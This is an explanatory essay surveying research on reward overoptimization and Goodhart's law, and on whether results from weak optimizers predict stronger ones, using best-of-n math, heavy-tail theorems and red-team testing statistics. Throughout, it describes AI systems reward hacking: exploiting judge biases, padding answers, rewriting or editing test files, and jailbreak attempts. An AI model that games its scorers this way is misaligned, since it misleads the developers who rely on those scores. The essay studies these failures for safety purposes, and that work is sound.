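# Can overoptimization measured with weak optimizers predict what much stronger optimizers will do?

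## The question and the ideas it depends on

Overoptimization happens when people keep improving a measurable stand-in for what they want after the thing itself has stopped improving or started to get worse. The problem is old in economics and public policy, and it now occurs throughout machine learning, where developers train and select AI systems by automatic scores. Researchers have measured it many times, but only with the optimizers available to them. It is still an open question whether those measurements can predict what much stronger optimizers will do. The answer affects anyone who tests a system at one scale and uses it at another.

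*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports an experiment that illustrates the difficulty. A small language model (Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with about 3 billion parameters) answered grade-school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark. For each problem it wrote N answers, a separate scoring model rated them, and the highest-rated answer became the final one. As N increased from 1 to 512, accuracy measured against the known solutions rose to a peak of 79.3% and then fell to 71.5%. On BigBench-Hard, a set of harder tasks outside mathematics, accuracy under the same procedure fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

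In one of their examples, the scoring model ranked a long, step-by-step answer about laundry first among 1,000 candidates, although the answer halved the wrong person's amount of laundry. In another, it ranked a short, correct answer 976th.

Suppose a developer had stopped measuring at the GSM8K peak. Based on that data, the developer would have expected more samples to help, but they could have lowered accuracy by nearly eight percentage points. A developer who measured up to 512 samples is better off, but still has no data on what happens with 50,000 samples, or when a far more capable model writes the answers.

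### Goodhart's law and its vocabulary

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975, he wrote about British monetary policy that a pattern observed in data usually breaks down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The popular version is blunter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

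The proxy is the measured score that someone optimizes in place of what they want, which is the true objective. In the GSM8K case, the proxy is the scoring model's rating and the true objective is a correct answer, which is easy to check. It is harder to check whether a summary is helpful, so experimenters often treat the output of a second, larger scoring model as the truth and call it the "gold" score.

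An exploit is a way of scoring high on the proxy without serving the true objective, like the long wrong answer about laundry. Reward hacking is the use of exploits by an AI system during training or testing. It overlaps with overoptimization, but one can occur without the other. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, proposes a working test for overoptimization, which is whether the proxy goes up and independently measured performance goes down from one step to the next. Wahi also describes a production system that would not count as overoptimized under this test. A change to its prompt copied a judge model's preferred vocabulary, which raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

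A proxy can also be inaccurate without being harmful. If a score is ten points too high for every output, it still ranks the outputs correctly, and optimizing it does no damage, however long it continues. The harm depends on whether the errors are concentrated in the outputs that optimization favors.

### Best-of-n, reinforcement learning and KL divergence

The GSM8K case uses best-of-n, which draws n outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n does not change the model, so it can only return outputs the model would occasionally have written anyway, but it does change how often it returns the rare ones.

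Wahi calculates this exactly for an imaginary model with five possible outputs, keeping the model and the proxy fixed and varying only the number of draws, n. The output with the highest proxy score has a true value of only 0.10, and the model produces it in 0.5% of draws. Another output has a true value of 0.90 and appears in 16% of draws. With one draw, the expected true value is 0.31. It rises to 0.68 at eight draws, when the bad output is still selected only 4% of the time. By 100 draws it has fallen to 0.29, and it approaches 0.10 as n grows.

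Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model instead of filtering its outputs. The model makes an attempt, the proxy scores it, and an update makes highly scored behavior more likely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main variants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the proxy is a reward model trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, the proxy is a program, such as a suite of software tests or a checker for math answers. But a checker that looks only at the final answer gives a lucky guess with invented reasoning the same score as a careful derivation. Because each update starts from the model that the last one produced, RL can make a behavior common even if the original model would almost never have produced it.

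To put amounts of optimization on one scale, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the optimized model's output distribution has moved from its starting point. Take an output of the optimized model and divide its probability under that model by its probability under the original one. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this ratio over the optimized model's outputs. The unit is the nat. Zero nats means that nothing has changed, and one nat means that the optimized model's outputs are typically about 2.7 times as likely as they used to be. For best-of-n there is a standard formula:

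KL = log n − (n−1)/n

Ten draws give 1.4 nats, 512 draws give 5.2, and 60,000 draws give about 10. A small step along the axis of a KL plot can therefore represent a very large increase in the number of samples.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one of them preferred. Choosing the best of n outputs can at most double the probability of the preferred one, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69 nats), while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice in n draws, which is usually the case with long texts.

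KL is also a poor measure for comparing optimization across methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that RL uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling, both to raise the gold score and to lower it through overoptimization, so the same KL corresponds to different amounts of optimization in the two methods.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

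Manheim and Garrabrant split Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which often occur together but have different implications for the unmeasured part of an overoptimization curve.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form. The proxy equals the true objective plus noise, so choosing the highest score also favors high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. The players will be tall but, on average, not as good as their height suggests. Gao and colleagues show that when the true value and the noise are both normally distributed, the expected true gain is a fixed fraction of the proxy gain, equal to the variance of the true value divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. The proxy overstates the improvement in this case, but the true objective never falls. A curve that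 turns down, like the one for GSM8K, therefore requires either a different kind of noise or a different mechanism.

In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit tracks wind damage well until the wind exceeds that limit. *Janus* (2026) reports a measured case from protein engineering. A model trained on sequences near the natural green fluorescent protein guided a search that moved away from those sequences, and the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9. Gao and colleagues expect extremal Goodhart to account for most of the downturn in their curves.

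Causal Goodhart involves changing the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the objective, as when a teacher raises grades by altering them in the register. Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. The standard example, which may be apocryphal, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

The adversarial kind makes extrapolation hardest. Gao and colleagues judged the models in their experiments too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their fitted laws may break down once models can. If they are right, deliberate manipulation did not affect their measurements, so fitting the curve more carefully would not predict its effect in stronger models.

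### What makes an optimizer stronger

"A stronger optimizer" can mean several things:

- It draws more samples.
- It takes more training steps.
- The model behind it is larger or better.
- It has finer control over its actions, or new actions and tools, such as a web browser or write access to the folder that holds the tests.

A search budget is the number of candidates, attempts or training steps that a given optimizer may use, so more samples or training steps increase it. A better model or a new tool adds capability, which is what the optimizer can think of and carry out in each attempt, whatever its budget. Wahi would describe some new tools as a change of environment. In Wahi's example, giving a system access to files is more than a small edit to its instructions if the main effect is to expose an answer key.

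*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) points out that a gain that looks like better design can come from more search, since the same agents with the same tools score higher when someone runs them several times and keeps the best result. But models can also differ when the amount of search is the same. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) gave different language models the same budget in an evolutionary search, where a model repeatedly revises earlier solutions, and their final results clearly differed. The models' unaided first attempts were a good predictor of these results overall, yet several models with nearly the same starting score (around 0.4) had widely different scores by the end.

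Roughly, a larger budget gives an optimizer more attempts of the kinds it already makes, while more capability changes which attempts are likely. The distinction is a practical one, because a language model ordinarily gives every possible text some positive probability. But an exploit that takes a long chain of correct steps may be so improbable for a weak model that a million samples would not contain it, while a better model might produce it on the first try. Because a curve of quality against n holds the model fixed, it can help predict the effect of drawing a million samples but gives very little evidence about a better model, however long the curve is.

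### What people expect beyond the measured range

The most convenient expectation is smooth continuation, meaning that overoptimization at high budgets would be more of what is already visible at low ones. A developer could then measure it only at low budgets and fit a curve to predict the rest. The best support for this expectation is that Gao and colleagues fitted simple curves to results from small search budgets and then predicted the gold score at much larger ones.

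Others expect overoptimization to begin suddenly, with little or no warning in the earlier data. *Embedded Agency* argues that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because it brings a sharp change in behavior as a system scales up. Some simulated environments have shown phase transitions, in which a small rise in capability sharply changes behavior and lowers the true objective. In the coding environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), visible hacking appeared only above a certain model size, in models that had also measurably learned what the flawed checker would accept.

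Sharp breaks can occur even when the model stays the same. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, had AI agents write programs that find short recurring patterns in DNA, scored them on a small synthetic test (the proxy), and rescored the results on a larger held-out benchmark. For programs that the model wrote in single, independent attempts, the two scores moved together over most of the range but diverged above a proxy score of about 0.87. Taking the best of more and more attempts lowered the held-out score, because the selection converged on one faulty program. A second pool of attempts, drawn with a different prompt, happened to contain no such program, and its held-out score never turned down. This is a problem for predictions that assume the curve will continue smoothly, because a single program in the tail determined the curve's shape, and a smaller sample could easily have missed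 it.

There is also an optimistic expectation that the true objective improves as capability grows, because a better model may understand the task well enough that doing it properly becomes the easy way to score. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on visible and held-out tests. The gap was generally smaller for more capable models, but it remained even for the strongest. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that handle images and text. Larger models hacked less, but the hacking rate was still 11.9% at 32 billion parameters with clean data and the better of two reward designs.

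Wang and colleagues interpret the trend in the opposite way. They describe exploitation as escalating with capability, from padding answers with extra words, to manipulating a judge's biases, to rewriting the tests. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because how often a model cheats is separate from how severe its worst cheating is. A model could cheat on fewer tasks than its predecessor but do far more damage when it does.

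## What mathematical theory says about continuing the curve

In Smith's DNA experiment, whether the held-out score started to fall depended on one faulty program in the tail. Theorists have studied this dependence on tails more generally, and their results show what a developer has to assume before extending a measured curve.

The simplest model splits an output's proxy score into two parts:

proxy score = X + Z

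X is an output's true value and Z is the scorer's error, and both vary across outputs. Optimizing here means keeping only outputs with high proxy scores. The quantity of interest is the average X among those kept.

### Normal errors

Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the true value X and an error Z, which are independent and each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Because X and Z have the same distribution, each contributes half of the proxy score on average. A proxy score of 4 therefore implies an expected true value of 2, and a score of 10 implies 5. With unequal variances, Gao and colleagues' fraction replaces the half. If the error has three times the variance of the true value, the expected true value is a quarter of the proxy score.

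More optimization always helps in this model, but higher scores take far more draws to find. A score of at least 4 occurs about once in 430 draws, and a score of at least 10 about once in 1.3 trillion.

The split is even because normal tails thin out so fast. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, note that of the normal draws at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are at least 5 above it. A total of 10 is therefore about 70 billion times as likely to come from an output of 5 and an error of 5 as from an average output and an error of 10.

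Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that X and Z are independent. If the two are jointly normal, the expected true value still follows a straight line at high scores, with slope

(Var(X) + Cov(X, Z)) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2 Cov(X, Z))

The slope is positive whenever the true value varies more than the error. It can be negative if the error varies more and tends to be high where the true value is low. For example, if the true value has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, the slope is −0.25. A line that slopes down does so from the start, so a developer would see the problem even with a very weak optimizer. If the true value and the error were jointly normal, then, measurements with weak optimizers would be enough to predict whether stronger ones would make things worse.

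Majka and El-Mhamdi also prove that the correlation between proxy and true value among the selected outputs shrinks to zero as selection gets stricter. This happens even while the average true value keeps rising, a case they call benign Goodhart. So a developer who finds no correlation among the top-scoring outputs can't conclude that optimization has stopped helping.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Formally, for every t > 0, e^(tz) · P(Z > z) grows without limit as z increases. Financial returns are a familiar example.

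Suppose the true value X is still normal with variance 1, and the error exceeds z with probability 1/z³ (for z of at least 1). An output can score 10 through error alone, without an unusually high X, and an error above 10 occurs once in 1,000 draws. A true value above 5 together with an error above 5 occurs about once in 436 million draws, so the route through error alone is more than 400,000 times as likely.

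Raising the bar from 10 to 11 selects almost entirely for larger errors. Errors above 11 are three quarters as common as errors above 10, whereas true values above 6 are about 290 times rarer than true values above 5.

At very high thresholds, the score carries almost no information about X. To pass a threshold of 100, an output with a true value of 2 needs an error above 98, which is only about 6% more likely than the error above 100 needed by an output with a true value of 0. The selected outputs therefore have nearly the same distribution of true values as an ordinary sample. Their average X is about 0.03, and it approaches 0 as the threshold keeps rising. Since mild selection raises average X, the curve goes up and then comes back down.

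Thomas and Kwa, joined by Adrià Garriga-Alonso, later published the exact conditions. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the expected true value returns to its original average if:

- X and Z are independent, and X has a finite mean.
- Z is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than heavy-tailed. It means that when the sum of two draws is very large, one extreme draw is almost always responsible.
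- X has a tail lighter than Z's by more than a linear factor: for some p > 1, t^p · P(X > t) / P(Z > t) goes to zero.

They also prove a result in the other direction. Suppose the error Z has a tail so light that P(Z > t + 1) / P(Z > t) goes to zero as t grows, as it does for a normal distribution. If the true value X is independent of Z, has a finite mean and has no upper limit, then the expected value of X grows without bound as selection gets stricter. When X and Z have similarly heavy tails, a very high score comes almost entirely from true value or almost entirely from error, with roughly even odds.

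### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers who train language models with RL often subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model. They hope that a model close to the original can't exploit the scorer's worst errors much. Kwa and colleagues prove that this fails when the reward is heavy-tailed, because for any average reward, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some model reaches that reward within the limit.

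An example of their construction uses the 1/z³ tail again, this time for the reward itself. The model behaves as before except once in 100,000 outputs, when it writes something that scores above one million. This adds at least 10 to the average reward. The original model wrote such outputs with probability 10⁻¹⁸, so they are now 10¹³ times as likely, and the KL divergence is about 10⁻⁵ × ln(10¹³), or 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, e^(−z), the same change would require about 10 nats, and choosing even higher scores would not reduce that.

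If the true value is light-tailed, it can't have risen much in a model this close to its starting point, even though the average reward can be enormous. This half of the theory requires the reward to depend only on the finished text, which is normal for language models, but it doesn't require X and Z to be independent.

Relaxing the penalty towards zero raises the expected true value without limit if X and Z are independent and light-tailed, X has no upper limit, and the proxy has a continuous distribution.

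The negative theorem shows that bad low-KL models exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL would more likely both grow under an ordinary penalty, which might let the true value grow too.

### Errors that depend on the true value

If X and Z are independent, selection can't make things worse than they were at the start, because a higher true value only makes an output more likely to pass. One commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* therefore objected to using "catastrophic" for an outcome that is merely no better than not optimizing. But if the error depends on the true value, it is easy to construct cases where selection does make things worse. In Wahi's five-output model, the true value ended well below its starting point because the proxy overrated a bad output the most.

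A critical review appended to Thomas and Kwa's post argues that a proxy's errors are usually not independent random noise. In the reviewer's example, a count of smiling faces tracks happiness well in ordinary circumstances but not in a world full of lifeless replicas of people. Similarly, an expert's rating of a research proposal means little if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation.

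With dependence, light tails no longer guarantee much. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true value is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when the true value lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The scorer is unbiased at every level of quality and has light tails. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large errors, and the expected true value can't grow beyond 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but selection also favors the top of the mediocre band, which makes it 1.)

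Even the rule that heavier tails are worse can reverse. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors coincide with low true values. The expected true value falls to zero, its minimum, and falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews this literature and includes other cases where the expected true value goes to minus infinity.

Dependence may also explain why overoptimization occurs in language models. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested looked light-tailed. If the errors were also independent of quality, light tails should have ruled out the downturns that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues favor the explanation that the errors depend on quality, but they allow that Gao's reward models may have had heavier tails.

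### Proxies that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a proxy that has no random error but omits some of what people care about. In their model, utility (the true objective) rises continuously with each of the world's L attributes, and limited resources force trade-offs among them. The proxy rises with some attributes and does not depend on the others, and the optimizer increases the proxy until it is as high as resources allow.

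If the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the optimizer could lower one further to raise the proxy. This isn't always harmful, and it can be arbitrarily harmful only if two more conditions hold. First, the feasible states above any given level of utility must form a closed and bounded set, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. When the first condition holds, we can pick any level of utility, and a low enough minimum for that attribute guarantees that the final utility is no higher.

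Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. A balanced system has 5 of each, for a utility of 20. A proxy that counts only revenue and engagement quality is highest with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a utility of 14.1. They simulated every pair of attributes as the proxy, and in each case utility eventually fell below its starting level.

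The theorem describes where optimization ends, but not when the decline begins. The paper also proves a local guarantee. If the proxy consists of the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources, and the optimizer never wastes resources, then raising the proxy raises utility, but only within some neighborhood of the current state. People have to choose a new proxy before the optimizer leaves that neighborhood, and a much faster optimizer could leave it between two checks.

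### The geometry of reinforcement learning

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains downturns geometrically, for problems with finitely many states and actions. It represents each policy, or rule for choosing actions, as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each state, with less weight on later steps. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction, and a policy earns more reward the further its point lies in that direction. The proxy and the true objective are two directions with some angle between them.

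Optimization typically starts inside the solid and moves straight in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true reward rises too. When the path hits a face, it has to turn and follow it, which may lower the true reward while still raising the proxy. Each new face bends the path again. The path before a bend contains no information about the face that causes it, so the true reward can rise steadily and then start falling at the next face.

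This picture gives a stopping rule for a developer who knows that the angle between the proxy and the true objective is at most θ. If the path runs at an angle φ to the proxy, the worst possible true objective lies at an angle of φ + θ to the path, and it begins to fall when that sum passes 90 degrees. The developer can detect this from the proxy alone, because the proxy gain per unit of distance is proportional to cos φ. The rule is to stop when this gain drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. If θ is 30 degrees, the developer stops once the proxy rises at less than half its unobstructed rate.

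Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small artificial environments such as grids and trees. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points without the rule, and in none with it. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

The guarantee also holds only if the real angle θ is no larger than the developer's bound. If it is larger, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. This angle measures how much the two rewards differ across the whole environment, including states that a weak optimizer rarely visits.

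A small error in one state can also do a lot of damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that receives a large reward M at a final goal but must then spend a very long time in another state. The proxy is correct everywhere except at an intermediate goal, where it gives a reward of M/20 at every step. If the delay is long enough, this exceeds the average reward per step from pursuing the final goal, so the best policy under the proxy stays at the intermediate goal permanently.

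### How often the curve can turn

We can describe the best-of-n curve more directly by ranking all of a model's possible outputs by proxy score, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). Let r(u) be the true value at rank u. Best-of-n returns rank u with density n·u^(n−1), which concentrates near 1 as n grows. The true value plotted at each n is the average of r under this density.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) derives four possible shapes from this: a steady rise, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and a steady fall. Which one occurs depends on whether r slopes up or down at the lowest and highest ranks. If this were the complete list, a developer who had seen the true value peak and fall would know it could never recover.

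However, their theorem is stated too broadly. It says that the curve turns at most once for any bounded true reward, but with r(u) = 0.318u − 0.603u² + 0.333u³ it turns twice, though the swings are small. The expected true value is 0.0413 with one draw, rises to 0.0437 with two, falls to 0.0423 with six, and then climbs towards 0.048. The single-turn result holds if r itself turns at most once, but that is again an assumption about outputs that a small search rarely returns.

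### Why weak measurements cannot settle it

Two proxies can behave almost identically over everything a weak optimizer reaches and very differently beyond it. Statisticians call this an identification problem. The weak optimizer's data fit both possibilities, so more careful curve fitting can't distinguish them.

Two versions of the additive model give an example. In the first, the true value and the error are both normal with standard deviation 1. The second is identical except that the scorer malfunctions on one output in a million, where the error has a standard deviation of 10.

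| Proxy score | Expected true value, no malfunctions | Expected true value, one malfunction in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.1 |

Without malfunctions, a score of at least 6 appears about once in 90,000 draws. In the version with malfunctions, a developer who checked 100,000 outputs would have about a 90% chance of seeing none, and would find the same straight line as in the version without them. Extending that line to a score of 10 would be right for the version without malfunctions but wrong by a factor of 50 for the version with them.

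Both errors in the table are light-tailed. In the second version, the expected true value eventually rises again, as the theorem for light tails requires, and reaches 9.9 at a score of 1,000. But a score of 1,000 is about 100 standard deviations out even for a malfunctioning scorer, so no search will reach it. Theorems about limits can be true but useless over the range a developer cares about, and knowing that the tail is light would not have prevented the mistake.

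The same thing happens with a verifier that either accepts or rejects answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyzes a system that draws N answers and submits a random one from those the verifier accepts. The system's success rate differs from what it would be with no false acceptances by at most N times the average false-acceptance rate. If the verifier wrongly accepts one bad answer in a million, 1,000 draws can lower the success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. At a million draws, the bound reaches 100 percentage points and rules out nothing. The chance that a search finds a particular rare exploit has to be calculated separately.

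### Checking the assumptions

The reply to the identification argument is that every scientific prediction relies on assumptions, and some of these can be tested. Kwa and colleagues tested the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. They also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score too highly. Using the top sequence 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average reward by only 0.026.

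This is evidence against the extreme heavy-tailed scenario, at least for these models, but much weaker evidence against a rare malfunction like the one in the table, which 16,000 samples would probably miss. The direct search can find rarer sequences than sampling can, but there are more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger search might find what theirs did not.

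A developer can also impose light tails by capping the reward. The cap removes the infinite-reward problem but not errors that depend on quality, and it can create new errors. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, capping a stock-trading agent's reward would remove its incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

Wahi derives a bound that assumes only that the proxy's error always lies within a range of width M. Optimization can then change the average error by at most M · √(KL/2). From 2 nats on, the bound is useless, because the average error can never change by more than M anyway. Best-of-n reaches 2 nats at about 20 draws, according to the standard formula. Predicting the effect of stronger optimization therefore requires knowing where the errors are, not just that they are bounded.

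Knowing how the proxy is structured can tell us more. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ with an expensive but trustworthy evaluation, such as expert judgment. In mathematics, a formal proof checker may leave so little room for error that the tail hardly matters. These checks are most convincing when they are based on how the scorer works, because that knowledge can apply to outputs nobody has sampled yet.

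Nearly all of this theory concerns a larger search budget, but a more capable model can change the distributions of both X and Z. Kwa and colleagues' tests give a hint of this. Starling's scores looked light-tailed on text from the Llama model, but the result was ambiguous on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The result of a tail test applies only to the scorer and the kind of output tested.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models how the effect of maximizing a proxy depends on the agent's capability. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true objective. But if the agent's capability is limited enough, and some mild further conditions hold, maximizing a proxy can improve on the status quo however little information the proxy contains. The paper calls this "Goldilocks'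 Law". The theorems establish that both regimes exist, but not how capable an agent has to be to move from improvement to catastrophe.

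## How likely a larger search is to find a rare exploit

A scorer that malfunctions on one output in a million, as in the example above, does no harm until a search finds one of those outputs. To see how soon that happens, suppose a fixed model produces an exploit with probability p on each attempt. The attempts are independent, and the exploit gets the highest proxy score whenever it appears. The chance that it wins a search of n attempts is

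1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in a million, this is about 0.1% for 1,000 attempts, 63% for a million and over 99.99% for ten million.

### Why the exploit seems to appear suddenly

If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance p of finding the exploit, the chance of finding it at least once passes 5% at about 51,000 attempts and 95% at about 3 million, a 58-fold increase in budget. Developers tend to raise budgets tenfold or a hundredfold at a time and plot the results on a logarithmic axis, where this rise can look like a jump because it spans less than two powers of ten. A smaller p moves the curve to the right on that axis but leaves it just as steep. For a one-in-a-billion exploit, the same rise runs from about 51 million attempts to 3 billion. On an ordinary axis there is no jump, because each extra attempt adds at most p to the chance.

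The average score gives almost no warning of a rare exploit. Suppose a search would answer 80% of questions correctly without the exploit, and the exploit always gives a wrong answer. If the exploit turns up once in a million attempts, a search with 1,000 attempts per question would have an accuracy of 79.92%. A developer would need about a million test questions for that drop to be twice the standard error.

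Reading the winning answers works better. With 1,000 questions and 1,000 attempts at each, there is a 63% chance that at least one winning answer is the exploit, though the developer still has to notice one strange answer among the 1,000 winners.

The assumption that the exploit always wins is important. Suppose instead that one output in 10,000 is the exploit and one in 1,000 outscores it. Small searches rarely contain the exploit, and large ones nearly always contain something that beats it. Under the exact best-of-n distribution that Beirami and colleagues derive, the exploit wins at most 3.5% of searches, and this peak comes at around 950 attempts. In very large searches, only exploits near the top of the proxy's range are likely to win.

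### How many exploits add up to a smooth curve

Several exploits on the same task don't smooth the curve by themselves. If ten exploits each have probability p and any of them beats every honest answer, they behave like a single exploit with probability 10p. Averaging across tasks does smooth the curve when p varies widely from task to task.

The table compares two cases. In the first, every task has an exploit with p equal to one in a million. In the second, p varies across tasks, with values spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in 100 million to one in 100.

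| Attempts per task | Share of tasks exploited, same p | Share of tasks exploited, spread p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 38% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 54% |
| 1 million | 63% | 71% |
| 10 million | over 99.99% | 87% |

In the second case, each tenfold increase in attempts after 1,000 adds about 17 percentage points. A developer who stopped at 10,000 attempts could extend this trend to predict the rest of the column almost correctly, even though each task still goes from safe to exploited over a 58-fold increase in attempts.

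Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in data from Pythia language models solving 128 math problems and from repeated attempts to jailbreak larger models with 159 harmful prompts. On each problem or prompt, the chance of no success fell exponentially with the number of attempts, k. But the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell only as a power of k, roughly k^(−b). When the average success rate is high, its negative logarithm is nearly equal to the share of tasks still unsolved, so if b is 0.3, ten times as many attempts cut this share by about half.

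They also proved, under mild conditions, that this power law appears exactly when the density of p across tasks behaves like p^(b−1) near zero. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the power law from such a density in a few lines, by averaging (1 − p)^k over tasks. The exception in the jailbreaking data was Llama 3 8B, whose success rate rose faster than a power law. Every prompt succeeded within the sampling budget, so no tasks with a tiny p slowed the average down.

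The smoothness therefore comes from the mix of tasks, and it lasts only if the tasks are similarly spread across smaller values of p. Suppose the tasks in the table's last column also share one universal exploit, such as a way to edit the test file, with p equal to one in ten million. At 10,000 attempts, it would affect 0.1% of tasks, too few to notice in the curve. Between 500,000 and 30 million attempts, it would come to affect almost all of them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the rare cases from the largest probabilities found in a small test, but their method also requires the pattern to continue.

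### What a clean test proves

Suppose a developer makes n attempts and finds no exploit. If p were 3/n, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this kind of bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. To rule out a rate of 1% with the same confidence, the developer needs 299 attempts without an exploit.

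But an exploit with p = 3/n has a 95% chance of turning up in the next n attempts. Keeping that risk below 5% limits the next search to about n/58 attempts. After a million clean attempts, that limit is about 17,000, and a developer who plans a million-attempt search needs about 58 million clean attempts first.

This is a worst-case calculation, and a Bayesian one gives a lower probability. If every value of p between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, then after n attempts that found no exploit, the chance of finding one in N further attempts is N/(n + N + 1). That is about 50% for a search as large as the test, and 5% for a search one-nineteenth the size. Someone who already expected exploits to be extremely rare would get a lower figure, but it would come mostly from their prior rather than from the test.

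Kaur also calculates how well a clean result distinguishes a harm rate of one in 1,000 from half that rate. With 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench test set, a clean result is 77% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it hardly helps tell them apart. More prompts help, but a better search procedure can help far more. Kaur imagines a red-teaming campaign that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failed campaign is then as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts in the earlier comparison. This is an argument for having people or models search deliberately for exploits. However, the 90% figure is hard to establish for exploits, because nobody can measure how often a campaign finds a kind that nobody has seen.

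*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) studies how models respond when a tool occasionally fails. It reports that at its three lowest failure rates, from one in 1,000 down to one in 10,000, none of the 90 test conditions contained a failure. Each condition had only 50 trials, so the formula predicts about 88 conditions without a failure, whatever the model does. On an aggregate plot, this looks the same as an effect that has disappeared.

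Developers' published zeros can be hard to interpret for a similar reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited such claims and found that OpenAI's selected result concerned repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks with up to 30 attempts each. We can't simply substitute either count for n in the formula. A reported 0% with no denominator is even harder to interpret, because it might be rounded.

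The 3/n rule covers one exploit, or one category of exploits, that the tester can recognize. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that the next session will contain any type of failure not yet seen. A developer can check the bound after every session and stop testing once it is low enough. In a test on real coding-agent sessions with 538 categories of failure, getting the bound below 10% at 95% confidence took 3,045 sessions on average, and 10% per session is still far higher than the other risks considered in this section. The bound is guaranteed only if the test tasks are drawn from the same distribution as real use, or from one that differs in a known way.

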